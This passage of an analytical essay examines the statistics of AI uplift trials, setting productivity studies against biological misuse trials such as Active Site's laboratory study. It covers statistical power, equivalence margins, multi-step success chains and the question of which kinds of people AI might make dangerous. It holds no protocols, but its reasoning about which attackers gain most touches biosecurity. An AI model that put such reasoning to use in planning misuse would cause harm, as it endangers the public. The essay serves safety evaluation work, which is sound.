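If the true effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, having only 16 developers adds a standard error of 0.2/√16, or 0.05, however many jobs they complete. Including it would widen METR's interval to between about 1% less time and 43% more. A sample of 16 can also miss a whole type of user. If one developer in ten gains enormously from AI, a random group of 16 has a 19% chance of including none of them.

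The study by Zhang and colleagues also benefited from repeated measurements. Its interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, implies 80% power to detect an odds ratio of about 2.

### Why a null result means different things

When a productivity trial has a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, the benefit remains unproven. A company thinking of buying the tool can wait, run a bigger trial or let staff try it anyway. If the tool works, the company loses some productivity in the meantime.

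A company may release a model with weaker safeguards because of a null result from a misuse trial, so OpenAI worried more about false negatives than false positives. A false positive can also do harm, by delaying releases or leading to safeguards that refuse legitimate biologists, but the company can relax the safeguards later.

This difference changes how much evidence a company needs before acting. Suppose missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Strong safeguards would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%, and a weak trial can't push the probability that low. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles the odds of success, a result reported only as "not significant" should lower that to 44% if the trial had 25% power, or to 5% if it had 95% power.

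*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that misuse researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends choosing the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern and planning for at least 95% power to detect it. It also recommends using lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

The number of participants needed to follow this advice depends heavily on the size of the effect a trial is meant to detect. The paper's example of a worrying effect is an uplift of 5 or more. If that means a fivefold success rate, a trial with Active Site's base rate would need fewer than 50 people per arm to detect it, compared with about 440 per arm to detect a doubling.

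*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% significance threshold because early false positives can set bad precedents in a new field. A threshold that strict makes sense before announcing that AI helps, but not for concluding that AI is safe, because a stricter test is more likely to miss a real effect. The advice to be lenient protects against that mistake, so the two recommendations are compatible.

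The upper end of the confidence interval is a better guide to how reassuring a result is. For Active Site's core sequence, the risk ratio could be as high as 2.62. With the control arm's success rate of 6.6%, that would mean about 17% of the AI arm succeeding, or 13 people instead of the 4 who did. The interval for the difference between the arms goes up to 6.9 percentage points, which would put the AI arm's success rate at 13.5%. The two figures differ because the control arm's success rate is uncertain, but both are at least twice the rate without AI.

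According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but not if it means a doubling. At the upper end of the interval for virus production alone, nearly 40% of people would succeed with AI, compared with 12% without it.

RAND's null result is also compatible with a wide range of effects. The control arm averaged 3.5 points, and RAND reported a difference of 0.22 points in its favour (p = 0.64). If that p-value came from an ordinary t-test, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Small misuse trials would be easier to interpret if researchers always published such an interval, along with what the trial had the power to detect, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

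### What would help, and what it costs

**Equivalence tests.** In an ordinary test, researchers assume that AI has no effect and look for evidence against that. In an equivalence test, they state a margin, the largest effect they would consider acceptable, and look for evidence that the true effect is smaller. Only the upper side matters in a misuse trial. If the margin is a risk ratio of 2, the trial is reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lies below 2. Noise widens the interval, so a small trial can't pass simply because it is noisy.

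Suppose AI makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed with or without it. Showing that AI doesn't double the success rate would then take roughly 370 people per arm for 80% power. Ruling out a fivefold increase would take only 70 to 80 per arm, about as many as Active Site had.

Researchers also have to agree on the margin before they see the results, because otherwise a company could choose one that its model passes. Active Site's upper limit of 2.62 would fail with a margin of 2 but pass with a margin of 2.8, the ratio below which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable in its 2025 planning trial. Anthropic's figure applied to scores for written plans, so it may be wrong for laboratory work.

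Differences in intermediate outcomes are easier to detect because more people reach the middle of a procedure than the end. Active Site preregistered a milestone for each task. In molecular cloning, 23.7% of the control arm reached it, compared with 28.6% of the AI arm. Detecting a doubling from 23.7% would take about 50 people per arm, instead of the 250 needed for the core sequence.

One objection to measuring partial progress is that someone who completes six steps out of seven has not made a virus, and AI might help with the easy steps but not the hardest one. Active Site's results make this a serious concern. In molecular cloning, more people with AI than without it reached each intermediate step, but slightly fewer finished. Some milestones may not even measure progress towards the final goal. In virus production, 10 people with AI reached the milestone but 14 met the standard for success,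 which used a different laboratory measurement.

Hong and colleagues reply that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. Small improvements at several stages can also add up. Suppose a procedure has three stages, and 40% of novices get through each one without AI and 50% with it. The share who finish rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial that counts only finishers would need about 280 people per arm to detect this difference. If everyone attempts all three stages, and their results at each stage are independent, combining the results from all three reduces that to about 100.

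The calculation assumes that AI helps at every stage. If one stage stops nearly everyone and AI doesn't help with it, gains at other stages barely change how many people finish. To find out whether AI helps at each stage, researchers would have to let everyone attempt every stage, even those who failed an earlier one, which costs more and makes the trial less like a real attempt. Intermediate outcomes can justify a larger trial or extra caution, but they can't replace the final outcome.

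Hong and colleagues used a pooled model, which narrowed the interval for the core sequence from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. The new interval is about half as wide on a log scale, which would normally take nearly four times as many people. The model required no extra laboratory time, but it relies on the tasks being alike. Most of the narrowing was at the lower end, and the upper end still allows a success rate of about 15%. The model therefore did more to weaken the case that AI hinders novices than to rule out a dangerous amount of help.

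Active Site's main problem was that its tasks were harder than it expected, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials in future. A small pilot might not help, because if 4 people out of 20 succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. A pilot of 50 people would probably have exposed the mistake, because a true success rate of 18.8% would produce three or fewer successes only about 1% of the time. But each of those 50 people would need eight weeks in the laboratory, as in the main trial, and by the time they finished, the models in the main trial might be out of date.

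## What do both kinds of trial fail to see?

More participants would narrow a trial's confidence interval, but the result would still cover only the models, users and task tested. People who rely on the result usually want to know about newer models, other users, or what happens after the task ends. Some of these gaps make AI look less useful or less dangerous than it is, and others make it look more so.

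### Out-of-date models

In an essay for METR on the lessons of the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti, who worked on it, counted four launches of leading models while it was running. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, when even the newest models tested were about six months old. The results of productivity trials also lag behind new models. Microsoft and Accenture tested Copilot in 2022 and 2023, and the analysis of their results dates from 2025.

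The delay usually makes AI look less helpful than it is now. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared three generations of coding tools using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. These estimates don't come from a randomized trial, but they suggest that a result from 2022 is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

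For misuse trials, Rodriguez and colleagues indicate how much the age of the models may have mattered. In Active Site's molecular cloning task, 60 people in the AI arm got as far as requesting materials. Only 29 of them used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If a better model had led all 60 to a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows how a better model could turn a null result into a sizeable benefit.

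Righetti doesn't think companies can run a long trial for every release, since they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. He proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep using quick automated tests for individual releases, and the trials would check whether those tests predict what people can do.

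The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He therefore considers skilled staff scarcer than money, especially people who can run a complicated study day to day. The trial took four people more than a year. At that pace, a trial every six months would need at least two or three teams working in parallel, though Righetti expects preparation to get faster. He also says adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use it, but measuring each model's effect separately would require an arm for each one, and Active Site's two arms were already too small.

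Righetti's proposal also depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Even for hosted models, the safeguards have to be ready by then, and Righetti thinks recent filters for dangerous requests took months to build. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

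### Skill with AI

Both kinds of uplift trial measure the model and its users together, so if participants use the model badly, the trial underestimates what a practised user could do with it. A company deciding whether to buy a tool may need only a result for ordinary staff, but a safety team also needs to know what an unusually skilled attacker could do with the model.

Participants in the AI arm of Active Site's trial all received the same training, but their AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens each. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be a poor estimate of the worst case. Other people may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial that starts when the model launches won't include those tools.

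The trial provides little evidence that greater skill at using the models would have helped. Many participants never showed the models a photograph, but those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). There was also no clear evidence that people with more experience of language models benefited more from access (P = 0.12). These checks covered only one task and had little statistical power. Comparing novices with each other also can't show what someone could achieve after years of daily practice.

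Many trials last only a few hours, which leaves little time to learn. If people get better at choosing when to use AI, a short trial will understate the long-term benefit.

Participants can also be *more* skilled than the people they represent, which biases the result in the opposite direction. Some of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they might have got more help than a typical person with no biology training.

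Differences in users' skill may matter less with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than models from 2026 do. If this trend continues, users who write poor prompts will come closer to getting a model's best work.

### Work done without a person

A model sometimes does better alone than with a user. On one set of biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% on its own, while novices with AI averaged 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so checking probably led some participants to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

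A trial of people using AI understates what the AI makes possible whenever a user could hand over the task. The gap between people using AI and models working alone varies. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, novices with AI did about as well as the average model alone. Choosing the best model after seeing the scores also gives the models an advantage that a user wouldn't have.

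Productivity trials have this blind spot too. A trial that times programmers working with AI doesn't measure how much a company would gain by giving a job to a coding agent and assigning the programmer to something else.

Laboratory work is harder to hand over to a chatbot, which needs robots to carry out the physical steps. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes more than 36,000 experiments over six months, aimed at making a standard test protein more cheaply. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

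People still chose the problem, set the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments, and supplied the laboratory. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools and also improved the biological materials, so the model's own contribution is unclear. The study also had no control arm of scientists using the same robots. Even so, trials that give a person a chatbot and a lab bench can't detect the effect of a model designing experiments for robots to run.

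Agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each agent saw the records available at the time and had to choose the next step. The test scored each choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with intervals of roughly 33% to 49%. A sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's could lose marks, and each agent tried each task only once.

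The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they knew enough to make better choices. A biologist could supply such a hint more easily than a novice. So agents may outperform novices on some tasks on their own and still do much better with an expert's help.

### Trained biologists at the bench

No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists doing lab work with and without AI. Productivity research also leaves out some programmers, because they now refuse to work without AI. In both cases, the people left out may be those who gain most from AI.

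A novice needs help with nearly everything, but a trained biologist may be stuck on only one or two steps, know what to ask and recognize a bad answer. A model could therefore help a biologist do harm well before it could guide a novice through a whole project. If so, a null result among novices does not rule out this danger, and companies that wait for novices to succeed will act too late. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

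The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates, that makes

300,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 300 potential attackers in the whole population, and 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 among those with doctorates.

Novices and people with doctorates would pose equal risk only if someone with a doctorate were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Experts might have that advantage today, if novices have almost no chance. But an AI system that gave novices even a small chance could make them the greater risk.

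The argument about experts concerns which group becomes dangerous first, while the one about novices concerns how large the risk could become. Timing matters more when deciding when to strengthen safeguards, so the absence of expert trials is a serious gap. The most useful participants may be people with a biology degree and a few specific gaps in their expertise, rather than novices or leading virologists. They might gain a great deal from AI, whereas someone who could already do the whole job has little to gain. There are also far more people with undergraduate degrees than with doctorates.

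Experts differ widely in experience, which makes it hard to form two similar groups. A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each biologist would do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and researchers would compare each person's two results. Suppose AI improves scores by half a standard deviation and a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6. For 80% power, a crossover trial needs about

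2.8² × 2 × (1 − 0.6) / 0.5² ≈ 25

biologists, compared with about 125 in a trial with separate arms. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and different enough that doing one didn't teach people how to do the other. With ordinary laboratory tasks, the same trial could show whether AI speeds up useful biology.

Trials of expert teams designing novel weapons would be even harder to run. Righetti points out that such teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and that the research needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting these trials now.

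### Averages and extremes

A company with 1,000 programmers benefits if AI makes the average programmer faster, even if the best one gains nothing. Researchers running a misuse trial have to consider the case where most people fail but one succeeds, which a comparison of averages can miss.

Suppose novices' ability to complete a dangerous project follows a bell curve, and only those at least three standard deviations above the average without AI can succeed. AI could change the curve in several ways.

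| Effect of AI | Average | Spread | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 1 | 0.13% |
| Everyone gains equally | 0.3 | 1 | 0.35% |
| Strong people gain, weak people lose | 0 | 1.2 | 0.62% |
| Weak people gain most | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.04% |

If AI only widened the spread in performance, the average wouldn't change, but more than four times as many people would succeed. If it mostly helped weak performers, the average would rise while the number of successes fell. A result based on averages can therefore understate or overstate AI's effect on the number of successes.

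Productivity trials give some support to the last row, since GPT-4 helped BCG's weaker consultants more than the stronger ones, and ChatGPT did the same for Noy and Zhang's weaker writers. But the participants did short tasks that most of them could already complete, so the best performers may have had little room to improve. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a project that almost everyone fails.

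A trial the size of Active Site's would probably include none of the people who matter here. Even with the widest spread in the table, an AI arm of 77 people has a 62% chance of containing nobody above the bar. Publishing the best result alongside the average, as Anthropic does, is useful but doesn't solve the problem, because on a bell curve the best of 12 people is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is nearly 4 above it. Researchers could recruit people who are already unusually capable, but they would then need equally capable controls.

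### What happens after the task

Software becomes useful only after someone reviews, tests and releases it and others start using it. Trials that measure only the code written can therefore overstate the final benefit. Demirer and colleagues followed the gain through these later stages. After developers adopted all three generations of AI tools, their commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

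They explain the difference by treating AI's output and human effort as complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a low value, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human review. In a simple version with equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people still have to review the code.

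Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

This evidence has weaknesses that a randomized trial would avoid. Developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a busy period. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They also found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption. Part of the 180% may still reflect the developers' plans rather than the tools.

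Misuse trials also leave out both earlier and later stages. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They caution that success would not show that a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project. Planning trials leave out even more, so a high success rate in either a laboratory or a planning trial would overstate how close participants were to a weapon.

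Untested stages affect absolute and relative uplift differently. Suppose AI raises success on the tested tasks from 10% to 20%, and 5% of those who succeed would also complete the untested stages, with or without AI. Overall success then rises from 0.5% to 1%. The gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to half a point, but the risk ratio is still 2. If AI also raised success on the untested stages from 5% to 7.5%, the overall risk ratio would be 3, and the trial would have understated it.

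Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They seem to have expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect, as human review does with code. Demirer and colleagues could check their own explanation against thousands of software releases, but human-caused outbreaks are too rare to provide a similar test of the forecasters' estimate.

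## Can the results be put on one scale?

METR's first trial found a 19% increase in working time, the Procter & Gamble trial found a gain of 0.37 standard deviations in graded quality, and Active Site's trial found a risk ratio of 0.79 for its core sequence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers can't combine findings from studies that use different definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis. Researchers can convert some results to a common unit, but the converted figure often depends as much on the task or the participants as on the AI.

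### Success rates

An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to an increase in success rate from 5% to 9.5%, or from 50% to 66.7%. The other two measures also behave differently as the base rate changes.

| Success rate without AI | With an odds ratio of 2 | With a risk ratio of 2 | With a gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 94.7% | Impossible | 100% |

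When few people succeed, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are close. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 5% of novices' answers were right without AI, so an odds ratio of 4.16 meant a risk ratio of about 3.5. In Active Site's cell culture task, where 55% succeeded without AI, the same odds ratio would mean an 84% success rate with AI and a risk ratio of only 1.5.

Risk ratios also have a ceiling. At BCG, 84% of the consultants without AI solved the brand case, so even if every consultant with AI had solved it, the risk ratio would have been only 1.19. Productivity trials often use tasks that most people can already do, and those trials can't produce the large ratios that misuse trials sometimes report.

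The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the brand case, 35% of the consultants with AI were wrong, compared with 16% of those without it. Consultants with AI were therefore 2.2 times as likely to be wrong, or 23% less likely to be right.

This matters within a single trial too. The table uses Hong and colleagues' published results for Active Site's five tasks, with odds ratios calculated from the number of people who succeeded.

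| Task | Success without AI | Difference with AI (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 4.2 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 13.6 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 12% | 6.3 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 3.8 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

AI helped most with cell culture and fourth most with RNA measurement when the effect is measured in percentage points, but RNA measurement ranks first and cell culture third when it is measured by risk ratio. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the two measures would still rank the tasks differently if the estimates were exact. A reader who has the base rate can convert either measure into the other.

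### Time

Converting a time ratio into a success ratio requires knowing how the share of people who succeed grows with time. Suppose AI cuts the time everyone needs for a task to 0.8 times what it was. The share who finish within 40 hours with AI then equals the share who would finish within 50 hours without it.

If 10% of people meet the deadline without AI, the extra ten hours could have very different effects:

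- If everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in any given hour, AI raises the success rate to about 12%.
- If most people only just miss the deadline, it could raise the rate to about 43%. (This assumes that times follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2.)
- If the other 90% lack a skill that no amount of extra time would give them, the rate stays at 10%.

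The time ratio is 0.8 in all three cases, but the risk ratio is 1.2, 4.3 or 1. METR's developers would eventually finish nearly all their tasks, so their risk ratio would be close to 1 however much AI slowed them down.

In Active Site's trial, AI had similar effects on the time taken for pipetting and cell culture, but different effects on success rates. The median time to pass the pipetting test was 2.0 days with AI and 3.1 without it, a time ratio of 0.66, but the risk ratio was only 1.05 because most people passed in the end. For cell culture, the medians were 31 days with AI and 45 without it, a time ratio of 0.69, and the risk ratio was 1.25. These times include days when people were working on other tasks, so Hong and colleagues treat them as a measure of overall efficiency. The difference in pipetting time was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

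Even with these records, researchers can't do a proper conversion. To predict the AI arm's success at cell culture from the time ratio, they would need to know how many control participants would have succeeded within about 77 days, but the trial followed them for only 53 days.

Productivity trials that measure both accuracy and speed have the same difficulty. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tests an AI agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who can access an organization's computer systems. Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate on average, and they worked 43% faster when accuracy was held constant. Their accuracy more than tripled on the task of finding gaps in the rules. On the task of merging overlapping rules, the accuracy gain was smaller, but they saved 60% of their time. Which task the agent helped with more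 depends on whether accuracy or speed is the measure.

### Standardized differences

Researchers often compare scores from different tests by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores. For success rates, an approximate conversion is

standardized difference ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio).

This assumes that each person has an underlying level of performance, that these levels roughly follow a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain level succeeds.

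The odds ratio of 0.35 for the brand case at BCG converts to a standardized difference of −0.57. For Active Site's cell culture task, an odds ratio of 1.79 converts to 0.32, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.69. The 0.32 estimate is close to the gain of 0.37 for people working alone with AI at Procter & Gamble, so AI may seem to have helped novices grow cells about as much as it helped professionals develop products.

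But the two figures use different units. In the Procter & Gamble trial, one unit is the spread in quality among solutions from experienced professionals. In the Active Site trial, it is the spread in underlying performance among people who had hardly worked in a laboratory. Neither trial shows how to convert one unit into the other.

The standard deviation depends on who takes part, even when the task stays the same. Suppose AI adds 5 points to everyone's score on a test. The standardized difference is 1 in a trial of very similar people whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.25 in a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 20. The same 5-point gain therefore looks four times as large when the participants are more alike.

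RAND's trial shows how misleading standardized differences can be. Plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans from teams without one. If the published p-value came from an ordinary t-test, the standard deviation was only about 0.75 points, because nearly all the plans were similarly poor. That would make the standardized difference −0.3, which looks nearly as large as the gain at Procter & Gamble even though the two groups' plans differed little in quality.

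Reports often leave out the spread. In its written results for the virology protocol trial, Anthropic gives averages of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, but no standard deviations. The difference between the models would be 1.15 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 2 failures, and 0.77 if it was 3.

### The gap to an expert

Another approach is to measure how far AI moves people towards expert performance:

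share of the gap closed = (AI arm − control arm) / (experts − control arm).

A result of 0% means that people with AI did no better than the control arm, and 100% means that they matched the experts. Zhang and colleagues had experts answer some of the same questions without AI, so we can calculate this share for two of their question sets.

| Question set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts | Share of gap closed |
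|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 132% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 150% |

On molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%, so the share was at most 78%, whatever the control arm scored.

This scale is easier to interpret than a standardized difference, but it depends heavily on how the experts took the test. They had much less time per question than the novices. If experts with more time had scored 35% on virology troubleshooting, the share would have been 76% instead of 132%.

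The measure also stops being useful once AI passes the experts. Mythos Preview by itself scored 57.4% on the virology troubleshooting test, which amounts to closing about 306% of the gap between the same baselines. It clearly did better than the experts, but that doesn't make it three times as useful as an expert.

The calculation fails if the control arm already performs as well as the experts, because it then divides by zero. The developers in METR's trial were the experts on their own projects, so they had no gap to close. The measure suits trials of novices, but many productivity trials study people who already know their job.

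Active Site had no expert arm, so any expert success rate has to be assumed. If trained biologists would succeed at both tasks 95% of the time, AI closed about 34% of the gap to expert performance in cell culture and 8% in virus production, even though virus production had the higher risk ratio. Both shares are far below those for the written questions, but they are only illustrative because they depend on the assumed 95%.

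### Hours of expert help

The results of both kinds of trial could be expressed as an expert-time equivalent, which is the number of hours of expert help that would produce the same gain as access to AI. This could work for both because a student and an attacker might each need help from a specialist if they didn't have AI.

To measure AI's help in hours of an expert's time, researchers would need extra groups that work with a human expert instead of AI, each for a different number of hours. Suppose 20% of people succeed with no help, 30% with 10 hours of an expert's time and 40% with 20 hours. If 35% succeed with AI, its help is worth about 15 hours. The researchers would also have to say what kind of expert they mean, because an hour with a leading virologist is not the same as an hour with a graduate student.

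None of the trials covered here has all these groups. The Procter & Gamble trial comes closest because it compared the gain from AI with the gain from a second person.

In the pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, staff helped people who got stuck, which suggests a cheaper method. A future trial could record how many minutes of help each person needed to finish. The difference between the groups with and without AI would show how much expert time AI saved.

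Anthropic already uses two related scales. Its red-teaming scores compare the model's help with that of specialists, starting with a junior with one or two years' experience, but don't convert that help into hours.

Anthropic also assigns hours to results on some automated AI research tasks. One task rewards making code run faster, and Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour and a 200-fold speedup with eight. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with standard software around the model, which rates just under eight hours, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup, which is beyond the top of the scale. These ratings measure the model's own work, not how much it helps a person.

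### Separate jobs and chains of steps

Even a good common measure of help wouldn't show what the help is worth. Suppose someone has five separate useful tasks to do, and AI raises the chance of success on each from 60% to 70%. On average, they complete 3.5 tasks instead of 3, a gain of 17%. Each completed task has some value even if the others fail.

A weapon needs every step to work. If five independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is

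0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

If AI raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or 16.8%.

A 1.17-fold gain on each step has become a 2.16-fold gain overall. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate jobs, average number completed | 3 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| Five independent steps, all must work | 7.8% | 16.8% | 2.16 |
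| The same, with two tries at each step | 41.8% | 62.4% | 1.49 |
| The same people pass or fail every step | 60% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Four steps improve, the fifth stays at 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

Participants in the Los Alamos pilot had to complete each day's work before starting the next, so the tasks formed a real chain. On the first attempt, 80% of the control arm completed day one, 25% of those completed day two, and the one remaining person finished. With AI, the rates were 100%, 60% and 100%. Multiplying the daily rates gives overall completion rates of 20% without AI and 60% with it, a threefold difference that came mostly from day two. This comparison is only an illustration because each arm had five people.

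The difference shrank after a second attempt. By then, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes out of five in the control arm, but describes only two, one on each attempt. The risk ratio therefore fell from 3 to either 1.3 or 2. An attacker with time and materials could also retry failed steps, so the simple chain may exaggerate how much small gains multiply.

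The steps may not be independent either. In Active Site's control arm, nine people succeeded at virus production, and five of them (56%) also succeeded at molecular cloning, compared with 18% of the whole arm. Capable or persistent people tend to get through several steps, which makes overall success more common than the product of the steps' success rates and usually reduces AI's combined effect. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, the effects they assumed AI would have on the three core tasks multiplied to 2.4, but allowing for the link between cell culture and virus production reduced the planned ratio to 2.15.

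The last row of the table matters most for interpreting misuse trials. One of its five steps has a 0% chance of success, so the project would fail even if AI raised the other four to 100%. If AI instead raises that step to 10% and the other four stay at 60%, overall success rises from zero to 1.3%. That may be the most important change a model could make, but it can't be expressed as a risk ratio because the base rate is zero.

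Long research projects also depend on several steps all succeeding. A new treatment needs a sound idea, experiments that work and a correct analysis, so small gains at each step can multiply. Unlike a failed attempt at misuse, a failed research project often leaves behind data, methods or software that other people can use.

Gains in useful work don't simply add up either. Anthropic says it would take far more than a doubling of its researchers' productivity to double the pace of AI progress, partly because each extra unit of research effort tends to achieve less than the one before. The harm from misuse uplift is also hard to judge from a ratio. Doubling a chance of one in a million and doubling a chance of one in a hundred both give a risk ratio of 2, but the second adds 10,000 times as much risk per attempt. Estimating the total harm would also require the number of attempts and the damage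 each could do, which uplift trials don't measure.

### A trial that would give a common scale

Researchers could avoid most of these conversions by designing one trial for both purposes. The same people would attempt matched pairs of tasks, using the same models under the same time limits. One task in each pair would be useful work, and the other would be a harmless stand-in for a step towards misuse. The researchers would randomly assign access to AI, and experts would attempt the same tasks without it. No published trial appears to have done this.

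Parts of such a comparison already exist. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several sets of biology questions, some general and some closer to misuse, and had expert scores for some of the sets. But they didn't randomly assign the novices to conditions or match the sets for difficulty. The Los Alamos researchers chose a single procedure that could represent either legitimate or illegitimate work, so their study can't show whether AI helps more with one than with the other.

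Matching the tasks would be the hardest part. Both tasks in a pair should involve similar techniques, have the same number of steps and be equally well explained online. A pilot study would need to confirm that people without AI succeed at both about equally often, since a difference in base rates would bring back the problem with ratios. If the tasks were too easy, the researchers could restrict the time or materials, as the Los Alamos paper suggests, as long as they did so for both.

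Refusals would also complicate the comparison, because a model with its safeguards on might refuse only the misuse task. A helpful-only model, which lacks those safeguards, would allow a fairer comparison. Adding a group that used the version with safeguards would show how much they reduce each kind of help.

The trial would have to be large, because the difference between two effects is harder to detect than either effect alone. Suppose the researchers want 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between AI's effect on useful tasks and its effect on misuse tasks. They need about 1,400 people if each person does only one task, but about 280 if each person does one task of each kind, both with AI or both without it, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6.

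With equal base rates, the researchers could compare the two effects directly in percentage points. They could also record completion times, and add groups that get different amounts of expert help to estimate how many hours of that help AI is worth on each task. The comparison would still cover only the steps that also occur in useful work, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Some of the later steps in making and using a weapon have no close equivalent in ordinary research.

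## Does a gain in useful work predict a gain in misuse?

Even without a common scale, a result from one kind of trial might help predict a result from the other. Prediction is easiest when useful and harmful projects involve the same work.

### One task, two readings

Active Site's novices learned skills that any student of molecular biology needs, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a wide interval. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were modestly useful to beginners in a laboratory, whether they were students or would-be attackers. If the trial is evidence that chatbots add little biological risk, it is also evidence that the same chatbots added little to laboratory training.

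This reasoning covers only the work done in the trial. An attacker would still face the steps that the trial left out, and a student would still have to choose a question worth asking and interpret the results. The trial's conditions also resemble an attacker's situation more than a student's, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help. A student usually has a supervisor, so a chatbot may add less to their training than the trial suggests.

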